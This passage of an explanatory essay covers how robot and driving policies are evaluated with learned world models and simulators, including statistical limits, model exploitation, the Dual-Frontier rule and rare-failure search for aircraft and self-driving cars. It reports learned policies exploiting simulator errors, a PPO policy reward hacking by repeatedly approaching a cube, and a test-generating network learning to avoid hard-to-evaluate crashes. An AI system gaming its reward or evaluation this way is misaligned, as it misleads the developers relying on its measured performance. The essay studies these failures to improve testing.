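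Closed-loop tests can also produce high correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies on the RoboArena leaderboard, using 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor. *ProWorld*'s 0.95 also comes from closed-loop tests, in which an older model, Ctrl-World, reached only 0.33.

### How much can six policies show?

The number of trials in these studies is large, but the correlation has only one point per policy. More trials make each point more precise without adding new ones. Fisher's approximation gives a rough 95% interval for a correlation r based on n points. It converts r to

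z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two results back.

| Comparison | Points | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 policies | 0.983 | 0.84 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| Veo, best policy in changed scenes | 4 kinds of change | 0.86 | −0.58 to 0.997 |

The Veo study's correlation of 0.86 is for a single policy across the four kinds of changed scene, not across the eight policies. With only four points, the confidence interval includes zero, and counting the ordinary scenes as a fifth point would narrow it only to between −0.09 and 0.99. The agreement in the order of difficulty is encouraging, but the correlation adds very little to it.

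Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the policies are a random sample from the population of interest, which they are not. The eight policies in the Veo study were all variants of one model, so their results may not carry over to a policy with a different design.

The correlation also depends on how widely the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose a simulator's predictions have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is about 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 4 points, it falls to 4/√(4² + 5²) = 0.62, although the simulator is equally accurate. The spread is usually narrow like this when a developer is choosing between late versions of the same policy.

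### Who judges the generated video?

In the Veo study, people scored the videos, and Choromanski and colleagues plan to replace these human scorers with vision-language models. Large evaluations would then need less human work, but the models' scoring mistakes would add another source of error. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) measured this error by giving GPT-5.4 twelve frames from each of 256 videos. On the true videos, its verdict matched the recorded outcome 81.6% of the time, so almost a fifth of the verdicts would have been wrong even with a perfect world model. On videos from two world models, its verdict matched 64.5% and 66.4% of the time.

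Such mistakes can cancel out in a success rate. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions, and the model and judge together produce ten false failures and ten false successes, the predicted rate is still exactly right. A small error in the success rate, like HF-WM's 2.4 points, therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable.

Generated videos also contain faults that real ones never do, and a judge has to check for them. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) lists three in its instructions to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro: an object that moves although the gripper never touches it, an object that keeps gliding towards the goal after the gripper has let go, and a sudden jump to the finished task. The judge must also state what caused the outcome before deciding whether the task succeeded, so that it does not rely on the final frame alone.

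Checking a model judge against people is useful, but people can't tell from a generated video whether the robot would have succeeded in reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared a specially trained judge's scores with human scores for video quality, physics and instruction following on more than 5,000 generated videos. The two gave the same score in 88% of cases and differed by two levels in less than 1%. But if the world model generates a convincing enough grasp, the human and the model judge will both count it as a success, even if a real robot would have failed to put the grapes in the box.

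### Acting in reality, seeing through the model

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, removes the judge altogether. A policy first plays a task normally and earns an average return (total reward) R₁. It then plays again, but now it sees only the frames that the world model predicts. Each action goes to both the model and the real environment, and the real environment awards the points. If this second average is R₂, the score is

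return retention = R₂ / R₁.

If a policy scores 200 points with real frames and 150 with predicted ones, the retention is 0.75. Successes that occur only in the world model's predictions don't raise the score, because the environment gives points only for real ones.

| | Veo study | HF-WM | WorldModelGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy chose its actions from | Generated images | Real images | Generated images |
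| Evidence of success | Generated video | Generated video | Reward from the environment |
| Judge | People | GPT-5 | None needed |

In environments that involve chance, even a good model can predict a possible future that does not happen. The benchmark therefore gives the model the real history so far at fixed intervals, while the policy still receives only predictions. The benchmark also supplies fixed policies, because a policy trained inside the world model could have learned to avoid situations where the model is wrong, which would make the model look better than it is.

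Retention depends on the policy and the task. Reka points out that a random policy would do equally well whatever it saw. A competent policy that barely relies on what it sees would also keep most of its score under a poor model. The "real" environments are also software, since the 125 tasks come from Atari games, simulated robots and similar sources. Running the same test on a physical robot would require moving its arms based on generated images, which is most dangerous where the model's errors are largest.

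### What agreement on a fixed set of policies supports

If a simulator has ranked several policies correctly, a developer can reasonably use it to decide which similar policies to try first on the real robot for similar tasks, and this could save a great deal of time. A correct ranking is much weaker evidence about safety, because safety depends on the absolute rate of rare events. Suppose a simulated robot injures nobody in 10,000 runs. If the simulator were exact, we could be 95% confident that the true injury rate was below 0.03%. HF-WM's average error in success rates is small for the field, but it is about 80 times as large as that limit. Its error in injury rates could be smaller or larger, but comparing success rates doesn't measure it.

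Veo's low success rates should also not be treated as a safety margin, because if the simulator underestimates how often grasps succeed, it may also underestimate the harms that begin with a successful grasp. For example, if a simulated robot fails to pick up a knife, the simulation cannot show it hurting someone with that knife.

The Veo study also provides little evidence about contact with unfamiliar objects. Its cloths and soft toys mainly changed what the robot saw. Only the unfamiliar objects changed what it had to grasp, and the policies did too badly with them for the comparison to be informative. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that video models simulate collisions between solid objects poorly and that larger models do not adequately solve the problem. The paired tests of video generators described earlier found a similar weakness for mass and friction.

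The policies in the Veo and HF-WM comparisons had not trained inside the simulators that tested them, so they had no opportunity to learn to exploit the simulators' errors. Tu and colleagues did try a little optimisation on 90 simulated tasks. At each decision, a policy proposed four actions, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and the policy carried out the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. Choosing among four proposals from the same policy gives little opportunity to exploit a faulty prediction. A policy that trains inside the model can try millions of actions, and its exploitability gap, the difference between its predicted and real performance, may be large even if the model ranked every earlier policy correctly.

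## Policies trained inside a learned model: how optimisation finds its errors

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a game inside a learned model of that game. The agent exploited the model's errors, so the researchers added randomness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits their paper with helping to establish the term "model exploitation", although engineers had used "exploit" in this sense since at least 1996.

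Adding randomness to a model's predictions makes it harder to exploit errors that depend on a precise sequence. Suppose an exploit works only if 20 predictions in a row come out a certain way. If noise has a 10% chance of upsetting each prediction independently, the exploit works only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the optimiser is much less likely to settle on it. But noise does not correct an error that is the same in every prediction. If a driving model halves every braking distance, the average prediction is still half the true distance after noise is added, and a policy trained in the model will brake too late.

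### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, ran into model exploitation while teaching a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of the robot moving and handling things without a set task. A video model with 1.4 billion parameters learned from these recordings to predict what the robot would see after each command. An extra output, trained on human labels, scored each image by whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside the generated video, with no demonstrations to copy.

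Reinforcement learning tries varied movements and makes those with a higher predicted reward more likely, whether the reward comes from a good grasp or a fault in the video. Here it found two faults. In one, the robot moved its empty hand into the lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it. A plausible cause of the first fault is that recorded hands in a lifting pose were usually holding the box, so the model learned to associate the two. If so, the model made an observational prediction where the policy needed an interventional one.

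The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the boxes did not jump. They added these recordings to the training data, trained the model further and ran the optimiser again. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total, about a fifth of the final data set. They also had a person wearing a headset control the simulated robot and note where the predictions went wrong.

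In the rollouts the paper shows, the repaired model no longer produces either fault. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. The paper gives no success rate from before the repair, so it is hard to tell how much the repair contributed. With only ten attempts, the result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A policy that only copied demonstrations succeeded 7 times.

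There is better evidence that the model's quality matters. Policies that Amigo and colleagues trained inside a smaller and less accurate model failed in all ten real attempts at this task, and in all ten at each of two others.

A different kind of failure occurred in another task, where a four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen even when the model's predictions are perfectly accurate, because the fault is in the reward.

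### Why optimisation is a harder test than average accuracy

Suppose an optimiser compares plans that are all equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average zero however many plans there are. But the optimiser picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour.

| Plans compared | Expected overestimate of the chosen plan |
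|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 points |

Real plans differ in value, which helps. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, the illusory share of the chosen plan's predicted lead over the average is

error variance / (true variance + error variance).

In the earlier example, the robot simulator's predictions have a random error of 5 percentage points. Prediction error accounts for only 6% of the winner's predicted lead when the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 61% when the standard deviation is 4 points.

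In practice the errors are also larger in some places than in others, and an optimiser can leave the region that the data cover. A model might value 9,999 actions correctly and give one worthless action a value of 100. Its average error is only 0.01, yet an optimiser that searches all 10,000 actions will choose the worthless one if every other action is worth less than 100. A test on recordings would probably miss the error, because people rarely record worthless actions.

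The exploitability gap is the optimised policy's predicted value minus its real value. In the braking example at the start, the planner expected a cost of 0.01 and incurred 0.90, so the gap was 0.89. A policy with a large gap can still be an improvement. If a model predicts a success rate of 95%, the real rate is 70% and the old policy managed 50%, the gap is 25 points but the new policy is 20 points better than the old one. A developer needs the gap to judge how far to trust the model's predictions about policies optimised against it, and the improvement to judge whether using the model was worthwhile.

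### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, asks when a model is free of such errors. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π really earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the model predicts. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

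This definition requires no optimiser. It asks only whether a reversed pair exists, not whether any training method would find it.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes every sufficiently small adjustment to at least one member, such as the set of all stochastic policies. The model either ranks all the policies in such a set in their real order or reverses at least one pair, unless every policy has the same value in reality or in the model. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

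Part of this is true by definition, since two rankings that differ must differ somewhere. The theorem also rules out rankings that differ only over ties. The result matters mainly because exact agreement is a strict condition. At every policy in the set, the adjustment that improves performance fastest in the model must also improve it fastest in reality. A model with even small errors about a complicated environment is unlikely to meet that condition.

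However, a reversed pair may be harmless. Suppose a policy has two settings. Each unit of the first adds one point to the real score and each unit of the second adds nothing, but the model predicts gains of 0.9 and 0.1 points respectively. Lowering the first setting by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.1 increases the predicted score by 0.001 and reduces the real score by 0.01, so the model is exploitable. But an optimiser that follows the steepest path in the model will mostly raise the first setting, so the real score will improve.

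The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous and partly observed environments, where most robots operate, to later work. The paper also gives no general guarantee for finite sets of policies, such as the eight in the Veo study.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Because tiny reversals don't matter much, the paper also defines a more forgiving standard. A model is ε-exploitable only if it reverses a pair in which both the real and the predicted difference exceed ε. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of any event at the next step, in any state and after any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the planner's effective horizon is at most

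H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the total. The paper calls H the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, it is 11 steps. With δ = 0.001 it is about 33 steps, so a model ten times as accurate allows a horizon only about three times as long.

A small example reaches this limit exactly. A machine earns one point per step while it runs. One button keeps it running, and each press of the other has a 1% chance of breaking it permanently. The model swaps the two buttons. Over an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button earns 11 points and always pressing the risky one earns 10, but the model predicts the opposite. Any longer horizon makes the difference more than one point.

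In *Dual-Frontier*, from September 2026, Zhu and colleagues derive a similar bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps. An error in the first transition can affect all the later rewards, an error in the second can affect all but one of them, and so on. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them exactly right, the error in a policy's total value over H steps is at most

δ × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = δ × H(H − 1)/2.

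Comparing two policies doubles the bound, because the model may overestimate one and underestimate the other. The figures below are for δ = 0.01.

| Steps | Largest possible total reward | Error bound for one policy | Error bound for comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 24.50 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.50 | 101 |

Over 10 steps, a predicted advantage of 9% of the largest possible reward is enough to guarantee a real improvement. Over 50 steps, it takes 49%. At 101 steps, or about ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, no predicted advantage is large enough to guarantee one.

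The bound is a plausible worst case. Zhu and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the model wrongly predicts a small chance, at each step, of getting stuck without reward. If that chance is 1%, the model's predicted total reward is off by 0.44 over 10 steps and by 10.5 over 50. In most real models, though, some errors cancel out and others don't affect the reward. The larger difficulty is that δ covers every state and action, including untried ones, so a developer who has only recordings can't know its value.

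### Acting only when the advantage exceeds the error

*Dual-Frontier* turns the bound into a rule. A controller starts with a trusted way of behaving and departs from it only if

predicted advantage − bound on model error − bound on estimation error > 0.

The last term covers chance variation in the simulated rollouts. A change that fails the test may still be good, so if its predicted advantage looks promising but is too small to pass, the controller keeps its old behaviour and the developer collects real data on that comparison.

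Zhu and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. Over 11,520 decisions, it reduced the rate of harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30%. The real data needed to approve a change grows with the inverse square of its margin, so confirming an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials.

The new data must include actions that the controller has not been taking. The construction in the paper's proof can be illustrated with a box-lifting robot that has three possible grips, A, B and C. Its planner compares only A and B, and its model predicts that all three will fail. The planner therefore picks A by default, and A fails every time. These failures are consistent with two possibilities. If B would have worked, the loss is entirely due to the model, because the planner would have chosen B with a correct one. If only C would have worked, the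 loss is entirely due to the planner, which never considers C.

The recordings from the two worlds are identical however long the robot keeps trying A, and the model's predictions about A are perfect in both. Trying B would show whether the model or the planner is at fault, but from these recordings alone, no one can do better than a coin toss. If B works some of the time, both contribute to the loss, and any estimate of the planner's share from the same recordings is, in the worst case, off by at least half of the total loss.

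One experiment used 400 pairs of worlds that shared a learned model and a passive record but differed in the effect of one untried action. From the record alone, the method identified the cause of the loss in 50.25% of cases, which the design more or less guarantees because both worlds in a pair have the same record. With data on the untried action, it identified the cause in every case.

The rule is only as reliable as its bound on model error. In a small world, a tester can try every action in every state, and the resulting bound holds for any policy an optimiser proposes. One such audit used 664 real trials to cover 200 successive proposals, whereas checking each proposal separately would have taken 350,400. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this. The alternative is to calibrate the bound on past decisions whose true outcomes are known. The calibrated bound holds on average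 over similar decisions, but Zhu and colleagues note that it doesn't automatically hold for the decisions that pass the test. This limitation is serious because an optimiser selects for cases in which the model's predictions are unusually optimistic.

### What researchers measure instead

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate world models and sorted the evidence into eight levels.

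| Level | What the evaluation checks |
|---|---|
| L0 | The output looks like a real image or video |
| L1 | Predictions match held-out recordings |
| L2 | The predicted scene fits the instruction and the task |
| L3 | The predicted scene obeys physics and geometry |
| L4 | Changing the action changes the outcome correctly |
| L5 | Predicted rewards and successes are correct |
| L6 | The model ranks a fixed set of policies correctly |
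| L7 | Using the model leads to better decisions |

The order reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on control. A model can do well at the higher levels without passing the lower ones, since some useful models produce no images at all, and high scores at the lower levels don't guarantee success at the higher ones. WorldArena, a benchmark cited in the survey, compared 16 measures of video quality with measures of usefulness and found that the two ranked models differently, which is another case of objective mismatch.

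About forty of the surveyed works use world models to evaluate or improve policies, or to generate training data for them. Evidence was most common at L1 and L7, and many papers reported only these two. About a dozen tested rankings of fixed policies. Yu and colleagues found essentially none that measured an exploitability gap. They note that they counted from the metrics in their own tables and did not check every appendix.

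If a policy works on the real robot at L7, any model errors it exploited evidently didn't stop it from working. That is a fair defence of the policy, but the gap between predicted and real results still needs measuring, because one success doesn't support the model's next prediction. A good final result can also come from a well-chosen reward, careful data filtering or an optimiser too weak to find the errors. The humanoid study doesn't give this gap, because it reports predicted reward inside the model and success rates on the robot, which are on different scales. The *Dual-Frontier* experiments come closer by counting how often a predicted improvement turned out to be harmful, but only in worlds with 16 states.

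For work on real robots, Yu and colleagues propose that researchers should at least carry out the plans that the optimiser scores highest in the model and report whether the plans succeed.

### Short rollouts, pessimism and repair

The most common defence is to keep rollouts short, so that the model predicts only a few steps from a real recorded state. In the 50-step example above, stopping after five steps reduces the model's part of the error bound from 12.25 to 2.35 (0.01 × (49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45)). But the method still needs an estimate of the value of the other 45 steps. If that estimate is learned from experience inside the same model, it brings the model's errors back in. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that a truncated rollout provides no guarantee unless the error of the final estimate is also bounded. Short rollouts also don't prevent large errors in a single step. If a rollout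 begins with the robot's hand almost in the lifting pose, the box may still jump within five steps.

Pessimism means subtracting a penalty where the model is uncertain:

score = predicted value − k × uncertainty.

A common measure of uncertainty is how much several predictions of the same future disagree. A penalty based on this disagreement works only if the predictions disagree most where they are most wrong. Amigo and colleagues checked this on 64 held-out recordings, with eight predictions for each. The spread of the predictions was about two thirds of the error (0.665) in the large video model and about a quarter (0.275) in the smaller one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". These recordings were ordinary, whereas an optimiser would search for situations where the model is both wrong and confident.

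Zhu and colleagues compared a pessimistic rule with their own on three benchmarks in which a language model must call the right software function. A world model proposes a revision to each call, and the rule determines whether the revision is accepted. The table gives success rates with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model.

| Rule for accepting revisions | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
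| Never accept | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always accept | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Pessimistic | 41.6% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| *Dual-Frontier* | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Pessimism helped a great deal on two benchmarks, but on BFCL v4 it did much worse than ignoring the world model. The *Dual-Frontier* rule did best on all three. Its developers made these comparisons themselves, and a wrong function call is very different from a physical failure such as a dropped box. Still, the BFCL v4 result shows that a cautious rule can accept too many bad proposals.

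Repairing the model, as in the humanoid study, has the advantage of replacing wrong predictions with real outcomes in the situations the optimiser reached, but it requires carrying out the exploit in the real world. This is acceptable when a robot reaches for a box and misses. It would not be acceptable to test a driving policy on a public road when it had learned to pass through other cars in the model, or to give a patient an insulin dose that looked good only because of a modelling error.

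Each round also corrects only the errors that the current policy found, and the next policy, trained in the changed model, may find others. The humanoid paper doesn't count the exploits in each round, so it's unclear whether later policies found fewer. The researchers collected less data in the last two rounds (0.72 and 0.43 hours) than in the fifth (1.00 hours), but the hours also depend on how long they chose to record.

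### When a search finds no exploit

An optimiser may search a repaired model and find no exploit even though one remains. If each independent search has a probability p of finding an exploit, the probability that four searches all fail is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches 53%. The humanoid study used four training runs per method. Even if all four found no exploit, a fifth could still have an even chance of finding one.

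The calculation also assumes that the fifth run uses the same method, and different optimisers find different faults. In the cube-pushing task, PPO learned the trick of approaching and retreating when episodes lasted 64 steps, but the researchers' own algorithm, trained with the same model and reward, did not. For speed, their algorithm estimates the direction of improvement with the smaller model. On the humanoid task, for the part of the calculation they could check, this direction was about 59 degrees from the one the large model implies (a cosine similarity of 0.52). An optimiser that follows a rough direction may miss exploits that a more exact one would find, which may make the resulting policy safer but makes the search a weaker test of the model.

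A test that finds no exploited errors therefore applies only to the optimiser, budget and starting states used. Yu and colleagues recommend an adversarial search for the plans with the highest predicted value, similar to the searches for crashes that engineers run on aircraft collision avoidance systems. The tester would then carry out a safe subset of the plans, on the real system or in a trusted simulator, and measure the gap between predicted and actual value. On a real robot, the gap remains unmeasured for every plan that is too dangerous to try.

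## Aircraft collision avoidance and simulated traffic: searching for rare failures

Aviation engineers search for collisions in simulators because real ones are too rare to learn much from. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem because road deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive.

### How many miles without a death?

If a fleet of cars causes λ deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

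In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

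A fleet with half the human death rate would probably still fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. The equivalent test for injuries would take only about four million miles without one, because human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

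The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, although developers keep changing the software. Simulation can cover the distance much faster, but nearly all of an ordinary simulation is also uneventful driving. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to steer simulations towards failures.

### Searching for near-collisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to replace an older one called TCAS. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb or stop descending. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for situations in which ACAS X prototypes failed. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

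A search with two aircraft starts from an encounter drawn from a statistical model of US airspace based on radar data. By choosing the seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step, the search indirectly controls how the pilots turn, accelerate, climb and descend. It cannot change ACAS X, and the simulated pilots always obey advisories, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The search still controls their turns and speed while they obey.

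The search tries to maximise a score with three parts:

- at every step, the logarithm of the probability that the airspace model gives to what happened;
- a large bonus if the encounter ends in a near-collision;
- if it doesn't, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.

The penalty indicates whether the search is getting closer to a near-collision. The logarithms make the search favor likely events, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one near-collision requires three moves with a probability of 10% each, and another requires a single move with a probability of 0.01%. The logarithms total −6.9 for the first and −9.2 for the second, so the search favors the first, which is ten times as likely.

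Lee and colleagues ran the search with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries many continuations and returns more often to those that scored well. With 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, it found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

In several of these cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who then obeyed an instruction to climb was climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction before obeying, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

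The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, and some of them exposed a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none of them gained any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which is good evidence that the search found a real flaw and not a fault in the simulator.

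### A found failure is not a failure rate

The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded. It is far higher than the chance of a near-collision in flight because the researchers started from encounters that were likely to go wrong, and the search then chose the pilots' moves. The search's score accounts for probability, but only for one path at a time. Calculating a failure rate requires the total probability of all paths that end in failure, and the search returns only the best path it has found.

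Designers need to know how often a failure occurs to decide what to do about it. ACAS X could guard against sudden dives by issuing advisories earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary ones. The change is worthwhile only if such dives are common enough. Lee and colleagues think the dives are even rarer than their model predicts, because the real system first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and the simulator omits these alerts.

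A large enough random simulation can estimate a rate. The paper reports such estimates for a later prototype of ACAS X from three sets of simulated encounters.

| Set | Encounters | Near-collisions with TCAS | Near-collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

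ACAS X does better than TCAS in all three sets, so the ranking seems fairly secure. But the ACAS X rate is about a hundred times higher in SA01 than in LLCEM, so the rate depends heavily on which encounters the simulation contains. None of these percentages is the risk on an actual flight.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a simulation, then corrects the results for their increased frequency. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of these cases. Such a crash happens once in 100,000 trips, so an ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce 50 of them.

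Now let the simulated driver cut in on half of all trips. A simulation of 1,000 trips then has about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash receives a weight,

weight = probability in ordinary traffic / probability in the test = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. The method gives the same answer with one five-thousandth as many trips. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to this kind of manoeuvre.

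The test has to be able to produce every event that could cause a crash. If it never produces a certain kind of crash, reweighting the results can't account for it, and the estimated crash rate will be too low. Choosing the test probabilities is easy for a single vehicle cutting in but hard in traffic, where many vehicles can each do something different every tenth of a second.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

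In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose these probabilities. They began with simulated traffic modelled on large data sets of recorded driving, and most vehicles in the test behave as they do in that traffic. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest threat makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. A few crashes with large weights make the estimate unreliable, so the network's training penalty for each crash grows with that crash's weight.

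Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. The "dense" version discards the moments when nothing the other vehicles do could soon cause a crash. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this filter removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained on all the steps did not improve.

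When the network generated its own training data, it could also exploit the training by no longer producing the crashes that were hard to evaluate. This avoided penalties, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore generated the data with a fixed rule that made a hostile move 1% of the time.

They compared the trained traffic with ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane highway, where each run covered 400 metres.

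| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million runs, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Approximate number of crashes | 37 | 10,100 |
| Runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, and testing with the trained traffic took about 2,100 times fewer runs. However, ordinary traffic produced only 37 crashes, so the comparison could miss a difference of up to about a third, and it is even weaker for individual types of crash.

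The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The tracks were otherwise empty, and a computer simulated the traffic around the car. The estimates reached the 30% precision after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Feng and colleagues calculate that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million runs, over 100,000 times as many. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic takes about 30 crashes, so these figures imply crash rates of roughly 1.2 and 1.4 per million runs.

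These track results are good evidence that the method can work with a real vehicle, but the tests did not cover everything that could cause a crash. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so no crash could result from failing to see one. To save effort, the researchers also used a simpler traffic model on the tracks than in their main simulations.

### When the traffic model is wrong

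Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from ordinary simulated traffic. They say results in this traffic can represent real-world safety because they built it from recorded driving. But a model built from recordings can still be wrong about events that the recordings rarely contain.

Suppose the dangerous cut-in really happens on one trip in 1,000, ten times as often as in the traffic model. The true rate of crashes from cut-ins is then 100 per million trips, but the model's estimate is 10. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error around 10 but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 100.

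| Simulated trips | Crashes from cut-ins | 95% interval, per million trips | True rate, per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 4 to 16 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 9.4 to 10.6 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 9.94 to 10.06 | 100 |

Importance sampling narrows the confidence interval sooner, but the interval still centers on the same wrong value. Each crash is weighted by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the sampled traffic, so if the first probability is ten times too low, the crash counts for a tenth of what it should.

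The error can also reverse a comparison between two cars. Car A crashes in 10% of the cut-ins, and five times per million trips for other reasons. Car B crashes in only 5% of the cut-ins, but 15 times per million trips for other reasons. In the simulation, A has 15 crashes per million trips and B has 20, but on real roads A has 105 and B has 65, so a developer who relies on the simulation will choose A, the more dangerous car.

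A modeller with little data could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten. If the cut-in happens on one trip in 1,000, recordings of 1,000 trips have a 37% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, 1,000 trips without a cut-in are compatible with any rate up to about one in 333. Still, measuring how often people cut in dangerously takes far less driving than measuring how often they kill someone, which is the main advantage of estimating a crash rate from the rates of its causes.

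In an example from *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019), more simulation reduced the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty about the traffic itself. Including the uncertainty about traffic raised the upper bound on the crash rate by a factor of about 1.5. This correction accounts only for the limited amount of data, so it would not reveal a mistake in the form of the traffic model.

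According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a simulator can match overall traffic statistics and still leave out dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. Each of these may be fairly common by itself, but a model that gives each a probability of 1% and treats them as independent will produce all three together once in a million trips on average. If rain tends to bring all three, they could coincide thousands of times as often.

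### Calibrating the rare events

One remedy is to adjust the simulated traffic until its crashes match real statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that dangerous events in a simulation may not occur at real-world rates, and they set the probabilities of human errors to fit crash statistics. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021.

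Calibration makes a large error in the total crash rate much less likely, but the statistics are incomplete. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimated 382 including unreported ones. A model that matches only the reported crashes would therefore produce about half as many as it should. The total can also be right while the mix of crashes is wrong, with too few cut-ins and too many rear-end collisions. Finally, people may behave differently around a self-driving car, and statistics about human drivers don't capture this.

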